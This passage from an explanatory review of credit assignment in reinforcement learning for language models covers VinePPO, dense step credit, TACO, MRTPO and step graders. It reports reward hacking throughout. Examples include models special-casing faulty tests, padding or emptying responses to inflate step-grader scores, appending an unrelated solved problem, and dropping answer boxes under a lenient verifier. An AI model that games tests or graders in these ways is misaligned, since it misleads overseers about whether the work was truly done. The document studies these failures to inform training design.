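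The sorting improved with more data. The gap grew as the researchers raised the number of prompts per batch from 16 to 96 and responses per prompt from 1 to 8. It shrank, and sometimes reversed, when nearly all responses succeeded or nearly all failed. This matters when a group's only success is an exploit, because the update then has no other success for comparison and reinforces everything peculiar to that response, including any accidental wording around the exploit.

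Many training programs divide the responses at random into smaller batches and update the policy after each one, which can separate a right response from the wrong responses to the same prompt. Keeping these responses together, and balancing right and wrong ones, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 37.8%, in an ordinary run that had collapsed, to 45.0%. Qwen3-4B's average rose from 49.1% to 50.8%. Experiments that compare uniform credit with finer credit should therefore control for batching too, because poor batching would make uniform credit look coarser than it needs to be.

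Cancellation does not remove exploits or habits that merely accompany success, because both are more common in rewarded responses. It also depends on shared wording. If every response pads its reasoning in different words, the updates from padding in right and wrong responses cancel only slightly within a batch, at least in the last layer. They can still cancel over many batches, as the equality in expectation requires, but they leave more noise in each batch. By this reasoning, finer credit should make the most difference for habits that take varied forms, though the researchers did not test this.

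### Values from sampled continuations

The cancellation results concern nominally uniform credit. VinePPO (Kazemnejad et al.) instead gives each reasoning step its own credit, which it estimates by sampling continuations at each step boundary, normally nine. If three of the nine continuations sampled before a step succeed, and eight of the nine sampled after it do, every token in the step gets +0.56. VinePPO discards the continuations without training on them.

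Kazemnejad and colleagues plotted these changes for competition problems and found that most steps had little or no effect on the chance of success. In one solution they show, a single step supplies the key idea, and after that step the policy always reaches the correct answer.

That pattern determines which habits the method can protect. Once the policy always succeeds, all nine continuations are right at every later boundary, so the credit for each later step is zero, with no noise. A habit of adding closing remarks after the solution is settled would therefore get no push. A habit of restating the question would still drift, because it happens early, where the noise is nearly as large as in the earlier example with eight continuations. Zhang adds that feeding text back into a model does not exactly restore the state in which it was writing, which can add noise. Zhang also notes that changing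 the continuing policy, the length limit or the verifier changes what the credit measures.

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained two models, RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B, on grade-school and competition problems. Every method generated 64 responses to each training question. At equal training accuracy, VinePPO had higher test accuracy than PPO and than three methods that give all tokens of a response equal weight: GRPO, the related method RLOO, and RestEM, which fine-tunes the model on its own right answers. RestEM did worst and overfitted near the end of training. That fits the cancellation account, because RestEM never trains on wrong answers and so has nothing to offset the incidental content of right ones.

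A model can raise its training accuracy either by learning a method that works on other problems or by memorizing the wording of solutions to problems it sees repeatedly. One plausible explanation for the gap is that uniform credit reinforces both, while step values give little credit to wording that doesn't change the chance of success. Kazemnejad and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Their measurements of KL divergence, which is how far a policy's predictions have moved from the initial model's, support the same conclusion. For a given KL divergence, VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, so less of the change in its behavior was unhelpful for accuracy. This is close to what we would expect from the argument about incidental habits. But KL divergence adds up changes of every kind, so it can't show whether the unhelpful changes were verbal habits, wrong methods or something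 else.

PPO also gives each token its own credit, so the two methods differ in how accurately they estimate credit rather than in how finely they assign it. PPO's value network explained 70% to 90% of the variance in outcomes, which is good by the usual measure. But its estimates were within 0.05 of the true value at most 65% of the time, compared with 70% to 90% for the sampled continuations. Its errors also grew toward the end of a response, perhaps because openings resemble the training data and later steps are more varied. The network would therefore be least reliable on an exploit that appears late in a response.

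GRPO and RLOO use uniform credit, but their runs also differed from VinePPO's in other settings. The closest test of precision alone is a set of VinePPO runs with one, three and nine continuations per step, which have the same average update and differ only in noise. RhoMath 1.1B's accuracy rose with the number of continuations. But these runs were not matched by training accuracy, so the less noisy ones may simply have learned faster.

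### More weight on the same step credit

A larger set of experiments found much smaller benefits. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) did 1,668 training runs on six small models and fixed their main comparisons in advance. To assign credit to steps, they cut each response at five fixed positions and sampled one, two or four continuations from each cut. Each of the six segments received credit equal to the change in the estimated chance of success over that segment. They added this credit to GRPO's uniform credit instead of replacing it.

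After 50 updates on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model with step credit was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than the model with uniform credit alone. On twelve new random seeds, the lead was 1.4 points with one continuation per cut, 1.8 with two and 1.0 with four. Using more continuations made little difference because sampling them accounted for only about 4% of the mean squared size of the update. Most of the noise must have come from elsewhere, such as the choice of prompts and responses. With four continuations per cut, the continuations made up 91% of all generated tokens, and at an equal token budget the model finished 14.3 points behind ordinary GRPO.

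The researchers also measured the ratio of useful signal to noise in each update. By that measure, an update with step credit was equivalent to about 1.6 ordinary updates. In the worked example about grading, exact credit reduced the number of responses needed by a factor of about 3.5. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the example concerned a single thought and the experiment covered all of a model's parameters. Still, the experiment suggests that precise credit may have only a modest advantage in real training, for exploits as well as for honest skills.

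Singh and colleagues then gave step credit more weight in a separate set of runs with a learning rate ten times as high. With weights of 1 or less, accuracy stayed within 3 points of ordinary GRPO. With a weight of 5, it ended 12.4 points lower. To see why, the researchers saved checkpoints from two runs at the high weight and compared the updates with a reference gradient, an independent estimate of the direction that improves accuracy. The cosine between the two stayed between 0.969 and 1.000, where 1 means perfect agreement. Meanwhile, accuracy on a fixed set of 100 problems fell from 25% to 12%. The policy's entropy rose from 0.21 to 0.58, so its choices became more random, and its KL divergence from the initial model was about 30 times that of the low-weight runs. Response length hardly changed.

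Accuracy can fall even when updates point in the right direction, because the gradient describes only a very small step from the current policy and a large step can overshoot. The reference was also an imperfect guide to accuracy. The researchers estimated it from continuations of at most 200 tokens, sampled with some randomness, but measured accuracy on full responses in which the model always chose its most likely token. The close agreement therefore shows that two samples of continuations gave similar step credit, but it is weaker evidence that following that credit would improve the measured accuracy. Singh and colleagues consider the results consistent with over-optimization, in which optimizing an imperfect measure too far worsens performance on the real goal.

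A control supports that reading. The researchers shuffled the step credit within each response, so the same values were attached to the wrong segments. At a weight of 4, the model with correctly placed credit ended 7.4 points below the model with shuffled credit, so large values alone do not explain the harm. Credit that consistently pushed the model in one direction apparently did more damage than scattered credit of the same nominal size, though the actual updates may have differed in size because shuffled credit partly cancels out.

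The way the researchers combined the two kinds of credit may also have mattered. At the weight of 5, they shifted the step credit to average zero within each response, divided it by its standard deviation, multiplied it by 5 and added the uniform credit. Suppose half the responses are right and each has six equal segments, one of which moves the chance of success from 0.5 to 1 or to 0, while the other five are idle and leave it unchanged. In a right response, the decisive segment gets about +12.2 and each idle segment gets about −1.2. In a wrong response, the signs are reversed. Uniform credit would have given every segment +1 in a right response and −1 in a wrong one, so this version of fine credit puts about twelve times as much credit on the decisive segment but also slightly more noise on idle habits. In this example, a weight of about 2.2 would have reduced the credit of idle segments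 to zero.

These runs limit what one can conclude from VinePPO's lower KL divergence. Step values were associated with less wasted change in the policy when they replaced a poor estimate and a penalty kept the policy near its starting point. When step values were weighted heavily and there was no penalty, they were associated with far more change and lower accuracy. If the step values had favored an exploit, the same heavy weight would probably have pushed the policy toward it, but the experiments did not test this.

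Step credit that takes less compute to estimate did change one visible habit, response length. Singh and colleagues trained a simple predictor to estimate the chance of success from the policy's internal state, and credited each segment with the change in that estimate. In nine runs on three Qwen3 models, accuracy was within about 1.6 points of that with uniform credit, but responses were 16% shorter. This is direct evidence that the choice of credit can change how a model writes without measurably changing its accuracy, but it isn't clear that precision was responsible. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the predictor's squared error was nearly six times that of an estimate from four sampled continuations, and its mistakes may have favored short responses. Length also affects reward when responses have a limit, so it was not purely a matter of style.

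### Answers without a box

The lenient verifier in these experiments led to a more serious change, in which models in some runs gradually stopped putting their final answers in a box. Models trained on mathematics often box the answer with a typesetting command, which makes it easy for a program to find. Singh and colleagues used a default verifier that read the boxed answer or, if there was no box, the last number in the response. They counted an evaluation as drifted if accuracy under this verifier was more than 10 points higher than under a strict verifier that accepts only boxed answers.

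Most of the drifted runs used uniform credit, and long or fast training made drift more common. Two of twelve Qwen3-4B runs on the hardest problems had drifted by the end. On Qwen3-0.6B, doubling the learning rate raised the number of drifted evaluations from 1 to 49 out of roughly 400. When the researchers retrained the affected setups with the strict verifier, none of 2,196 evaluations drifted, and accuracy did not fall.

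The name suggests random drift, and the box does have almost no effect on reward under the lenient verifier. When the last number is the right answer anyway, the box adds no reward, and noise can weaken the habit of using it. The differences between seeds fit this account. So does the effect of the learning rate, but a higher rate would also speed up a steady pull away from the box. The length of training is more informative in principle, because doubling it should double the effect of a steady pull but increase typical random drift by only about 40%.

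Some of the evidence points to selection, meaning that responses without a box earned more credit. In a few early runs, the researchers gave extra credit to correct answers that were shorter than the other correct ones in their group. Leaving out the box saves tokens, and two of three Qwen3-4B runs stopped boxing. Their accuracy fell to 16.5% and 7.7% under the strict verifier but stayed high under the lenient one. Selection is the more likely explanation for these runs, although there were only three.

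The length limit may have played a part in the runs without that bonus. A response that runs out of room can still pass the lenient verifier if the last number before the cutoff is right. One drifted run ended with 99% of its responses cut off, yet the verifier scored its accuracy at 42.5%. On the twelve seeds run with both verifiers, the limit cut off 36% of responses at the end of training under the lenient verifier and 24% under the strict one. The lenient verifier therefore weakened the pressure to finish an answer properly. Weaker pressure lets a habit fade by chance, but doesn't by itself favor leaving out the box. The box even has a small advantage under the lenient verifier, because it protects a right answer from a stray number later in the response.

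Exact credit would have preserved the box if drift caused its loss, but would have reinforced the omission if selection caused it. The available comparisons are too weak to show which happened. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, no run with credit from sampled continuations drifted, but neither did any run with uniform credit on the same problems, and the uniform-credit runs made several times as many updates. Two of the 24 runs that credited changes in the predictor's estimate ended without the box, compared with none of the 24 under uniform credit. If both groups were equally prone to drift, two drifted runs would both be in the predictor's group about a quarter of the time.

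An experimenter could answer the question directly by sampling continuations from the point where the policy is about to write the box. The experimenter would force the policy to write the box in some samples and omit it in others, then score both sets with the lenient verifier and any length bonus used in training. Equal average scores would suggest drift, and a higher average without the box would suggest selection.

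## Correct answers that contain bad steps

The models that stopped boxing their answers were trained with a lenient verifier, but training can also promote unwanted behavior when every rewarded answer is right. The reasoning behind a right answer may contain steps that developers would not want to reinforce. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Ariana Azarbal, Victor Gillioz and Alex Turner tested whether such steps can change a model's later behavior.

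### Training only on honest answers

The experiment used short programming problems, each with a few test cases, one of which was wrong. The task in one problem was to find the smallest of three numbers, but the wrong test listed 20 as the answer for 10, 20 and 0. A program can pass such a test only by special-casing it, which means making an exception for that input. The researchers called any answer that special-cased a test a hack.

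Azarbal and colleagues followed three steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, wrote responses under a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's request. The prompt told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case them, and warned that it would otherwise get no reward. Under this prompt, 28% of responses were hacks.
2. The researchers removed the hacks. They sampled ten responses to each problem, used another model to pick out honest ones, and discarded any hacks that remained. Azarbal then checked the data by hand and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed, which left 146 responses.
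3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these responses with the system prompt deleted, a procedure they call re-contextualization.

For comparison, they also fine-tuned the model on honest responses with the system prompt left in place. Neither model's training data contained any hacks. On new problems of the same kind, the model trained without the system prompt hacked significantly more often than the original model, while the model trained with it hacked less often.

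The reasoning in the training data was less clean than the answers. Half of the responses mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. In the smallest-number problem, the model noticed the wrong test, considered adding a condition to get around it, and then wrote the correct function. In another response, the model decided to comply with the faulty tests but wrote code that returned the right answer. But of ten responses chosen at random, Azarbal judged seven innocent, one borderline and two suspicious.

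A possible alternative explanation is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the text has no visible connection to the trait. It happens mainly between models that share a starting point. Azarbal and colleagues tested this explanation by training other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's responses. Re-contextualized training made GPT-4o hack more. It made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini hack less, but these models already hacked a lot, and training with the system prompt left in place reduced their hacking even more. They conclude that subliminal learning can't be the whole explanation, though it may have added to the effect in GPT-4o-mini.

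They also report that re-contextualized training on honest answers produced nearly as much hacking as standard training on hacks alone. A commenter on the post objected that this comparison is misleading. Standard training kept the system prompt that asked for hacks, so the model could learn to hack when told to, without becoming more likely to hack unprompted.

The most informative missing control is training on the answers without the reasoning. If hacking still rose, the reasoning could not be the main cause. Several commenters proposed this test and expected the effect to shrink or vanish, and Azarbal agreed it would be valuable. The researchers confirmed the result only in this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. They are also almost certain that re-contextualization is not why today's leading models hack.

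### Why the thoughts spread

This experiment used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. The training raised the probability of every token in a fixed set of responses, as if each token had a credit of +1 and each discarded response had a credit of zero. RestEM, the weakest method in the VinePPO comparison, also trains only on successful responses, but it trains on them with the same prompts that produced them, while this experiment generated responses with one prompt and trained on them with another.

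The effect of that change is easy to calculate. Let $p$ be the chance that the model writes a thought about special-casing under the training prompt, and let $q$ be the share of training responses that contain one. Using the same logit as in the earlier examples, the average push on the thought is

$$q(1-p) - (1-q)p = q - p$$

Training therefore makes the thought more common if the data contain it more often than the model would write it, and less common otherwise.

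Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the thought of special-casing appears in 40% of responses under the system prompt. The model hacks in 55% of those responses and in 10% of the others, which gives the 28% overall. After the hacks are removed, 25% of the remaining responses contain the thought. If the system prompt stays in place, $p$ is 40% and the push is −0.15, so the thought becomes rarer. If the system prompt is removed and the model would then have the thought in only 5% of its responses, the push is +0.20, so the same honest responses make the thought more common.

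In the data, the model also rejects the hack after thinking about it, which should make it less likely to hack once it has that thought. Overall hacking rises only if the thought becomes common enough to outweigh this. One commenter suggested that this happened because the model had weaker habits about how to reason than about what to answer, so its reasoning changed more. The same explanation fits GPT-4.1, which already hacked so often that training on purely honest answers mostly taught it to stop.

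Ordinary reinforcement learning would not create this push, because the policy learns from its own responses to the training prompt. If a thought had no effect on reward, its frequency would only drift at random, like that of the idle habit. The experiment is therefore direct evidence that reinforcing thoughts about hacking can increase hacking even if every answer is honest, but not that uniform credit reinforces such thoughts in reinforcement learning.

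### What exact credit would have done

Nobody has repeated the experiment with token-level credit, so we can only infer its likely effect. Suppose the reward is 1 for an honest answer and 0 for a hack. In the example, the value starts at 0.72 and falls to 0.45 after a thought about special-casing. Exact credit is 0.45 − 0.72 = −0.27 for the thought and 1 − 0.45 = +0.55 for the later steps that commit the model to an honest solution. The thought gets negative credit even in responses that end honestly, because it made an honest answer less likely.

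Uniform credit would also discourage the thought on average if training included the hacks. An honest response gives the thought +0.28 and a hack gives it −0.72. Since 45% of responses with the thought are honest, the average is again −0.27. The filter in the experiment discarded the hacks, which would have counted against the thought. Exact credit would therefore have made an unusually large difference there, because it would have replaced a credit of +1 in every retained response with a penalty.

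Other remarks about the tests would get different credit. In one response, the model promised to pass all the tests and then wrote a one-line function that it would probably have written anyway. If the promise didn't change the chance of an honest answer, its credit would be zero. Noticing that a test is wrong might raise that chance, since it gives the model a reason to ignore the test. In that case, exact credit would reinforce the observation.

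The values above are for a model that continues under the prompt that encourages hacking. The same thought might do less harm under a plain prompt, though the rise in hacking suggests that it still does some, unless subliminal learning caused the rise. The credit estimates would also be noisy. With nine continuations before the thought and nine after it, as in VinePPO, the estimate in the example would have the wrong sign about 7% of the time.

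The verifier mainly determines whether the thought is penalized or rewarded. If responses were rewarded for passing every test, the only successful ones would be hacks, and precise credit would reinforce the thoughts that led to them. Precise credit would discourage those thoughts in this experiment only because the labels already separated honest answers from hacks.

### Tokens and the computations behind them

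Turner had suggested that perfect labels might still lead to bad generalization, and took the result as support for the view that reward reinforces the computations that produced it. On this reading, training reinforced the model for doing the right thing for the wrong reasons, which made it do the wrong thing more often. Turner says the view inspired the experiment, but that the prediction was less specific than the result.

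A commenter replied that this conflates two claims. One is that the text a model writes on the way to an answer affects how it generalizes, and the other is that the computation that produced the text does. The experiment tests the claim about text, while Turner's earlier writing was about computations. A gradient update makes the tokens more likely through whatever change does so most easily, and that change could involve a different computation from the one that originally produced them. The commenter still thought Turner's claim was probably true to a large extent.

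The gradient for a connection in a neural network is proportional to the activity of the unit that feeds it, so an update doesn't change the outgoing connections of a unit that is inactive at that moment. What the network is computing therefore limits what training can strengthen. But the update also strengthens connections from active units that played no part in the original choice of token, as long as those connections could make the token more likely.

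Re-contextualization makes the gap between text and computation especially wide. GPT-4o-mini presumably wrote about passing the tests partly because the system prompt told it to. That instruction was absent during fine-tuning, so the update had to make the same words more likely by strengthening something besides the computation that read and followed it, perhaps a general readiness to think about tests.

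Token-level credit has the same limitation. Suppose one model writes honest code to produce working software, and another writes honest code because it expects a judge to inspect it. If both write the same tokens and are equally likely to succeed from each point, exact credit assigns them the same values, so it can't favor one motive over the other. It can discourage a written thought about special-casing, but penalizing the thought might lead the model to stop writing it down while continuing to hack.

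Others disputed how new the result was. Oliver Daniels pointed out that researchers had discussed policies that earn high reward for the wrong reasons long before 2022. Another commenter answered that those discussions were mostly about wrong goals that help a policy earn reward, whereas this model learned a reflex that did nothing to earn it. A third thought that the result follows from how policy gradients work and needs no theory of goals. The calculation above supports the third view as an explanation of how the thoughts spread, since $q - p$ depends only on how often they appear in the data. It doesn't explain why the thoughts led to hacks on new problems, which depends on what the model had already learned.

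### Less credit for surprising tokens

Estimating the value of every thought takes a lot of compute, so some methods use a sign of bad steps that is easier to compute. *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* proposes Tail-Aware Credit Calibration (TACO), which reduces the positive credit of tokens to which the policy assigned low probability. The motivation is that sampling occasionally produces a very unlikely token, such as a garbled symbol or a word in another language, and the response may still reach the right answer. Claude Opus 5.5 marked local errors in a small model's better-than-average responses and found between 1,942 and 3,119 faulty tokens at each checkpoint examined during the first 50 GRPO updates.

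TACO gives each token a risk score:

$$r_t = -\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - H_t - \log\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

The first term measures how surprising the token was. $H_t$ is the policy's entropy at that point, which is how surprising its tokens are on average there. The constant $\alpha$, normally 0.01, sets how far a token's surprise must exceed that average before the method treats it as risky. If the score is positive and the response earned positive credit, the token's credit is multiplied by

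$$w_t = 1 - \lambda\,(1 - e^{-r_t})$$

where $\lambda$ is normally 0.9, so a token always keeps at least a tenth of its credit. A token with a probability of 0.5% keeps about 60% where the policy was nearly certain of something else, with an entropy of 0.1. Where the policy was unsure, with an entropy of 2, the same token keeps all of it. A token with a probability of 0.01% in the near-certain context keeps only about 11%.

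In one training response, a model interrupted its work on a triangle problem with a malformed table, some Korean text and the word "Daisy", then restated the problem and answered correctly. GRPO gave every token a credit of about 2.65, the amount a response gets when it is the only correct one in a group of eight. TACO reduced the credit for the garbled tokens but not for the later solution steps.

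TACO raised average accuracy on eight mathematics and science benchmarks by 2.2 to 3.2 percentage points over GRPO in four models. When the researchers trained for twice as long, GRPO's accuracy on a competition benchmark leveled off and then fell, while TACO's kept rising. The choice of tokens mattered in an ablation on the smallest model, where TACO averaged 31.7%, compared with 27.0% when the researchers applied the same credit reductions to random tokens. Removing all positive credit from the risky tokens gave 29.1%, so some rare tokens were apparently worth learning.

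These experiments measured accuracy, response length and entropy, not dispositions, so TACO's effect on dispositions has to be inferred from its formula. The formula seems to offer only narrow protection. Restating the question is common and predictable, so it would keep full credit. A fluent thought about special-casing would too, because each word is likely given the words before it. An exploit that began with a surprising token might lose credit at first, but the reduction would disappear once the exploit became likely under the policy.

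Like the reallocation schemes described earlier, TACO changes the average update. Suppose a rare token has no effect on reward, and half of the responses that contain it succeed. If TACO cuts the token's positive credit from 1 to 0.11 and leaves its negative credit at −1, the average update falls from 0 to −0.445. TACO therefore discourages rare tokens even when they do no harm. This may help against garbled text, but it doesn't make credit more precise in the sense of the advantage formula.

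### Separate credit for separate rewards

A bad step can also go uncorrected because the response earned credit for something else. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* gives an example in which a model reasons about a question and writes a query in SQL, a language for retrieving database records. The model gets one reward for using the required format, another if the query runs, and a third if it returns the same result as a reference query. In one response, the format was right and the query ran, but the model wrote "at least 30" where it needed "more than 30".

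The usual approach adds up the credit from the three rewards and gives the total to every token. If the format and the running query each earned +0.5 and the wrong result earned −0.7, every token would get +0.3, including the faulty comparison. The paper's method, MRTPO, places each reward's credit separately. As described earlier, it compares the policy's predictions with and without the information that one verifier uses. For the third reward, that information is the reference query, and seeing it changes the prediction most where the response went wrong. The weight of token $t$ for reward $k$ is

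$$w_{k,t} = 0.5 + 0.5\,\frac{q_{k,t}}{\bar q_k}$$

where $q_{k,t}$ is the size of the change in prediction and $\bar q_k$ is its average over the response. Suppose the comparison has no relevance to the format, average relevance to whether the query runs, and five times the average relevance to the result. Its weights are 0.5, 1 and 3, and its credit is 0.25 + 0.5 − 2.1 = −1.35, before a final rescaling. The mistake now gets a clear penalty in a response that gets positive credit overall.

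The researchers compared MRTPO with a method that computed the same credit for each reward but spread it evenly across the response. MRTPO's average accuracy on database queries was 1.3 points higher in a 3-billion-parameter model and 1.6 points higher in a 7-billion-parameter one. Its gains were 2.4 and 3.2 points on a test of following instructions with constraints absent from training. The largest difference was in how quickly models learned the required format for calling software tools. After 10 training steps, models trained with MRTPO produced it in 97% of test cases, compared with 2% for the even spread, though final accuracy was similar. Shuffling MRTPO's weights within each response removed the gain on database queries.

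The researchers did not test for dispositions here either, but one habit changed. The smaller model's responses to database questions were 40% shorter than when credit was spread evenly. The researchers attribute this to the third reward, which gives less credit to reasoning that doesn't affect the query. This explains the change only partly, because such reasoning also gets less blame when the query fails, and the two effects should roughly cancel.

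MRTPO has less of TACO's bias against particular tokens, because its scores depend on what the policy predicted at a position, not on which token it then wrote. But it can increase random drift in choices that the verifier can't judge. If the database in the example has no record with the value 30, "at least 30" and "more than 30" return the same result and earn the same reward, so neither has an advantage on average. The weight of 3 at that position still triples the random pushes toward one or the other. If a shortcut earned more reward than honest work, placing extra weight on it would also strengthen the average push toward it. The paper acknowledges that more efficient optimization also makes misspecified rewards easier to optimize.

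## Step graders and the behaviors that exploit them

Developers must find a bad step inside a right answer before they can penalize it. Many use a step grader, a learned model that scores each step. The training program treats these scores as rewards during the response, either alongside the final reward or instead of it. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a step grader on PRM800K, a dataset where people labeled each step of many mathematics solutions as right or wrong.

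VinePPO's step values come from the verifier, whereas a step grader is a second source of reward with its own flaws. A policy can exploit those flaws even if the verifier is perfect.

### Adding up the scores or taking the lowest

The usual way to turn step scores into credit is to give each step the sum of its own score and all later ones. Cheng and colleagues propose using the lowest score instead. If the scores are $r_1, \dots, r_n$ and step $w$ has the lowest, the two rules are

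$$G_t^{\text{sum}} = \sum_{i \ge t} r_i \qquad\qquad G_t^{\min} = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & t \le w \\ 0 & t > w \end{cases}$$

They took the idea from another use of step graders, which is to choose the best of many finished solutions. Developers usually rank solutions by their worst step, since one mistake is enough to spoil a proof or calculation.

Suppose a model writes a plan, makes a calculation mistake, and then draws a conclusion that follows from the mistaken result, so its final answer is wrong. The made-up success rates are 50% when the model continues from just before or just after the plan, and 10% when it continues from just after the mistake.

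| Step | Grader's score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum | Exact credit from an answer checker |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plan | +0.8 | +1.0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Mistaken calculation | −0.4 | +0.2 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Conclusion | +0.6 | +0.6 | 0 | −0.1 |

The sum and minimum columns leave out the average that training normally subtracts. Even so, they show that the sum rewards repetition. If the model restates its plan twice more, at 0.8 each time, the total rises from 1.0 to 2.6, even though the answer is still wrong. If it writes the plan three times and never calculates anything, the total is 2.4. Under the minimum, extra steps can't raise the score, because the worst step still scores −0.4.

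Using the minimum removes the reward for padding but adds a reward for stopping before the first mistake. A model that stops after writing the plan raises its lowest score from −0.4 to 0.8.

To avoid rewriting the training program, Cheng and colleagues multiply each score by a weight proportional to $e^{-r/T}$, with $T = 0.1$, then sum the results as usual. In the example, the mistaken calculation gets more than 99.99% of the weight, so the sum is almost exactly the lowest score.

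### Thinking without solving

Padding had already appeared in an earlier experiment, described in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, with a reward that combined an answer checker and the sum of the step scores. The model began to write long strings of tiny steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. In one response, the first five steps scored a total of about 4.8, but the return for the whole response was 146.42. Most of the filler steps shown scored below 0.2, but any positive score adds up if the model can repeat it.

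Gao and colleagues tried two fixes. One subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero, so another good step adds nothing. The other uses the differences between neighboring scores, so the intermediate scores cancel when the differences are summed. Both made training more stable.

Cheng and colleagues used a grader with a record score on a benchmark for finding the first mistake in a solution, but summing the grader's scores caused Qwen2.5-Math-7B to collapse at update 25 of training. By update 80, the model's average on five mathematics benchmarks was about 30%, compared with 39.5% before training. One response from training shows how this happened. It had three steps of general thinking followed by six solution steps, some of them wrong. Summing made the thinking steps more likely and the faulty solution steps less likely, so the model learned to discuss problems without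 solving them.

With the minimum, the same model reached 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% it reached with an answer checker and no grader. Runs with the grader also needed only about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark. But every run that relied on the grader alone eventually led to a new exploit. Around update 270, the minimum step score rose while the share of right answers fell sharply, because the model had learned to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. These replies, the extreme case of stopping before the first mistake, got high scores because the grader processes text from left to right and cannot detect that no solution will follow.

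A different exploit came from the baseline, the average that training subtracts to reduce noise. One version subtracted the other responses' average score per step, once for the current step and each one after it. Suppose each response earns 0.6 in total and the others have six steps, for an average of 0.1 per step. At its first step, a three-step response gets 0.6 − 0.3 = +0.3, while a nine-step response gets 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3. The model learned to put its whole solution into one enormous step. A baseline leaves the average update unchanged only if it doesn't depend on what the policy does next, but this one depended on how many more steps the policy took.

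Checking the final answers on a tenth of the problems, about 800 out of 8,000, prevented the late exploit of empty replies during the run and raised the average to 53.3%. The policy presumably could not tell which problems had an answer check, so an empty reply risked losing reward on any of them. The gain in accuracy is less certain than the gain in stability, because 4.5 points of the 5-point lead over the answer checker alone come from a single benchmark, and the results are from the best checkpoint of each run. On two other base models, the combination of step grader and answer checks led by 3.8 and 2.7 points.

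Answer checks did not prevent every collapse. When the researchers doubled the weight of the step scores in a run with Qwen2.5-7B, long, repetitive responses with right answers appeared at update 361, and training collapsed by update 365. Counting such responses as wrong helped little, because the model produced kinds of repetition that the detector missed. Uniform credit may have made the problem worse, because the answer checker's share of the credit went equally to every token, including the repeated text. Exact credit would have given nothing to repetition that came after the answer was settled.

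### More steps, fewer steps and stock sentences

The exploit a model finds depends closely on how the formula counts steps. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained a grader that writes out its reasons before judging each step, and then used it in several ways to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. One reward combined the share of correct steps with the grader's overall verdict:

$$R = 0.4 \times \frac{\text{correct steps}}{\text{all steps}} + 0.6 \times \text{verdict}$$

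A solution with one bad step out of ten gets 0.36 from the first term. If the model splits the easy arithmetic into more steps, so that only one in thirty is bad, the solution gets 0.39. The gain is small, but the model learned to exploit it during training. One problem that took 19 steps at update 80 took 39 at update 270.

Another formula had the opposite effect. It gave each correct step a reward of 1 divided by the number of steps in the solution, then compared that reward with the average over all steps in the group. A ten-step solution earned 0.1 per step, while a one-step solution earned 1. Without a separate penalty to prevent it, the model learned to put everything into one step.

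Rahman and colleagues also trained with the overall verdict alone. Without strict rules on answer format, the model attempted the problem it was given, then appended and solved an unrelated one. The grader judged the appended solution and gave full marks. Rewards reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 updates, while accuracy on the actual problems fell to nearly zero.

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition problems with step scores as its only reward. One grader estimates the chance of success, and the reward was its score for the last step. That reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. The researchers then had another model rephrase the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward fell from 0.64 to 0.47, compared with 0.25 before training.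 They attribute the lost reward, 43% of the gain from training, to style.

The other grader looks for mistakes, and the researchers used its lowest score as the reward. Within 100 updates the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The model answered every problem with one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. This grader had held up well when the researchers searched directly for text that would inflate its scores on flawed solutions, so resistance to that kind of attack is weak evidence of what reinforcement learning will find. The problems were also far too hard for such a small model, so there were almost no right answers to reinforce instead of the exploit.

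### When step scores stop helping

Step scores can be useful early in training and harmful later. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit movie trailers, a job that takes dozens of turns of viewing footage and calling tools. One AI model scored each turn, and the outcome reward came from an automatic comparison with the real trailer, a different AI judge or both. The credit for turn $t$ was

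$$A_t = A^{\text{outcome}} + \lambda A_t^{\text{turn}}$$

where $A^{\text{outcome}}$ is ordinary GRPO credit and $A_t^{\text{turn}}$ compares the turn's score with scores for the same turn number in other attempts. The method did not sum future turn scores, so summation can't explain what followed.

With $\lambda$ fixed at 0.5, the turn scores continued to rise, but the outcome reward fell after update 30. The model kept inspecting footage and gathering evidence. It made 166 tool calls per task, compared with 52 for the model trained on outcomes alone, and time or length limits cut off 44.1% of its attempts, compared with 0.3%. The judge could see the earlier turns but scored each turn separately, so each further inspection may have looked sensible.

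The researchers then repeated the training but reduced $\lambda$ to zero between updates 20 and 30:

| Training | Overall score | Score on the longest task | Attempts cut off |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 0.3% |
| Turn scores throughout | 0.334 | 0.239 | 44.1% |
| Turn scores reduced to zero | 0.447 | 0.293 | 6.2% |

The benefit was largest on the longest task, adding sound and transitions to a rough cut. Attempts at this task also mixed good and bad turns the most, so uniform credit should be least informative there. The scores average repeated tests of one final checkpoint per method, so they don't measure variation between training runs. The researchers chose the period for reducing $\lambda$ after seeing when the first run went wrong.

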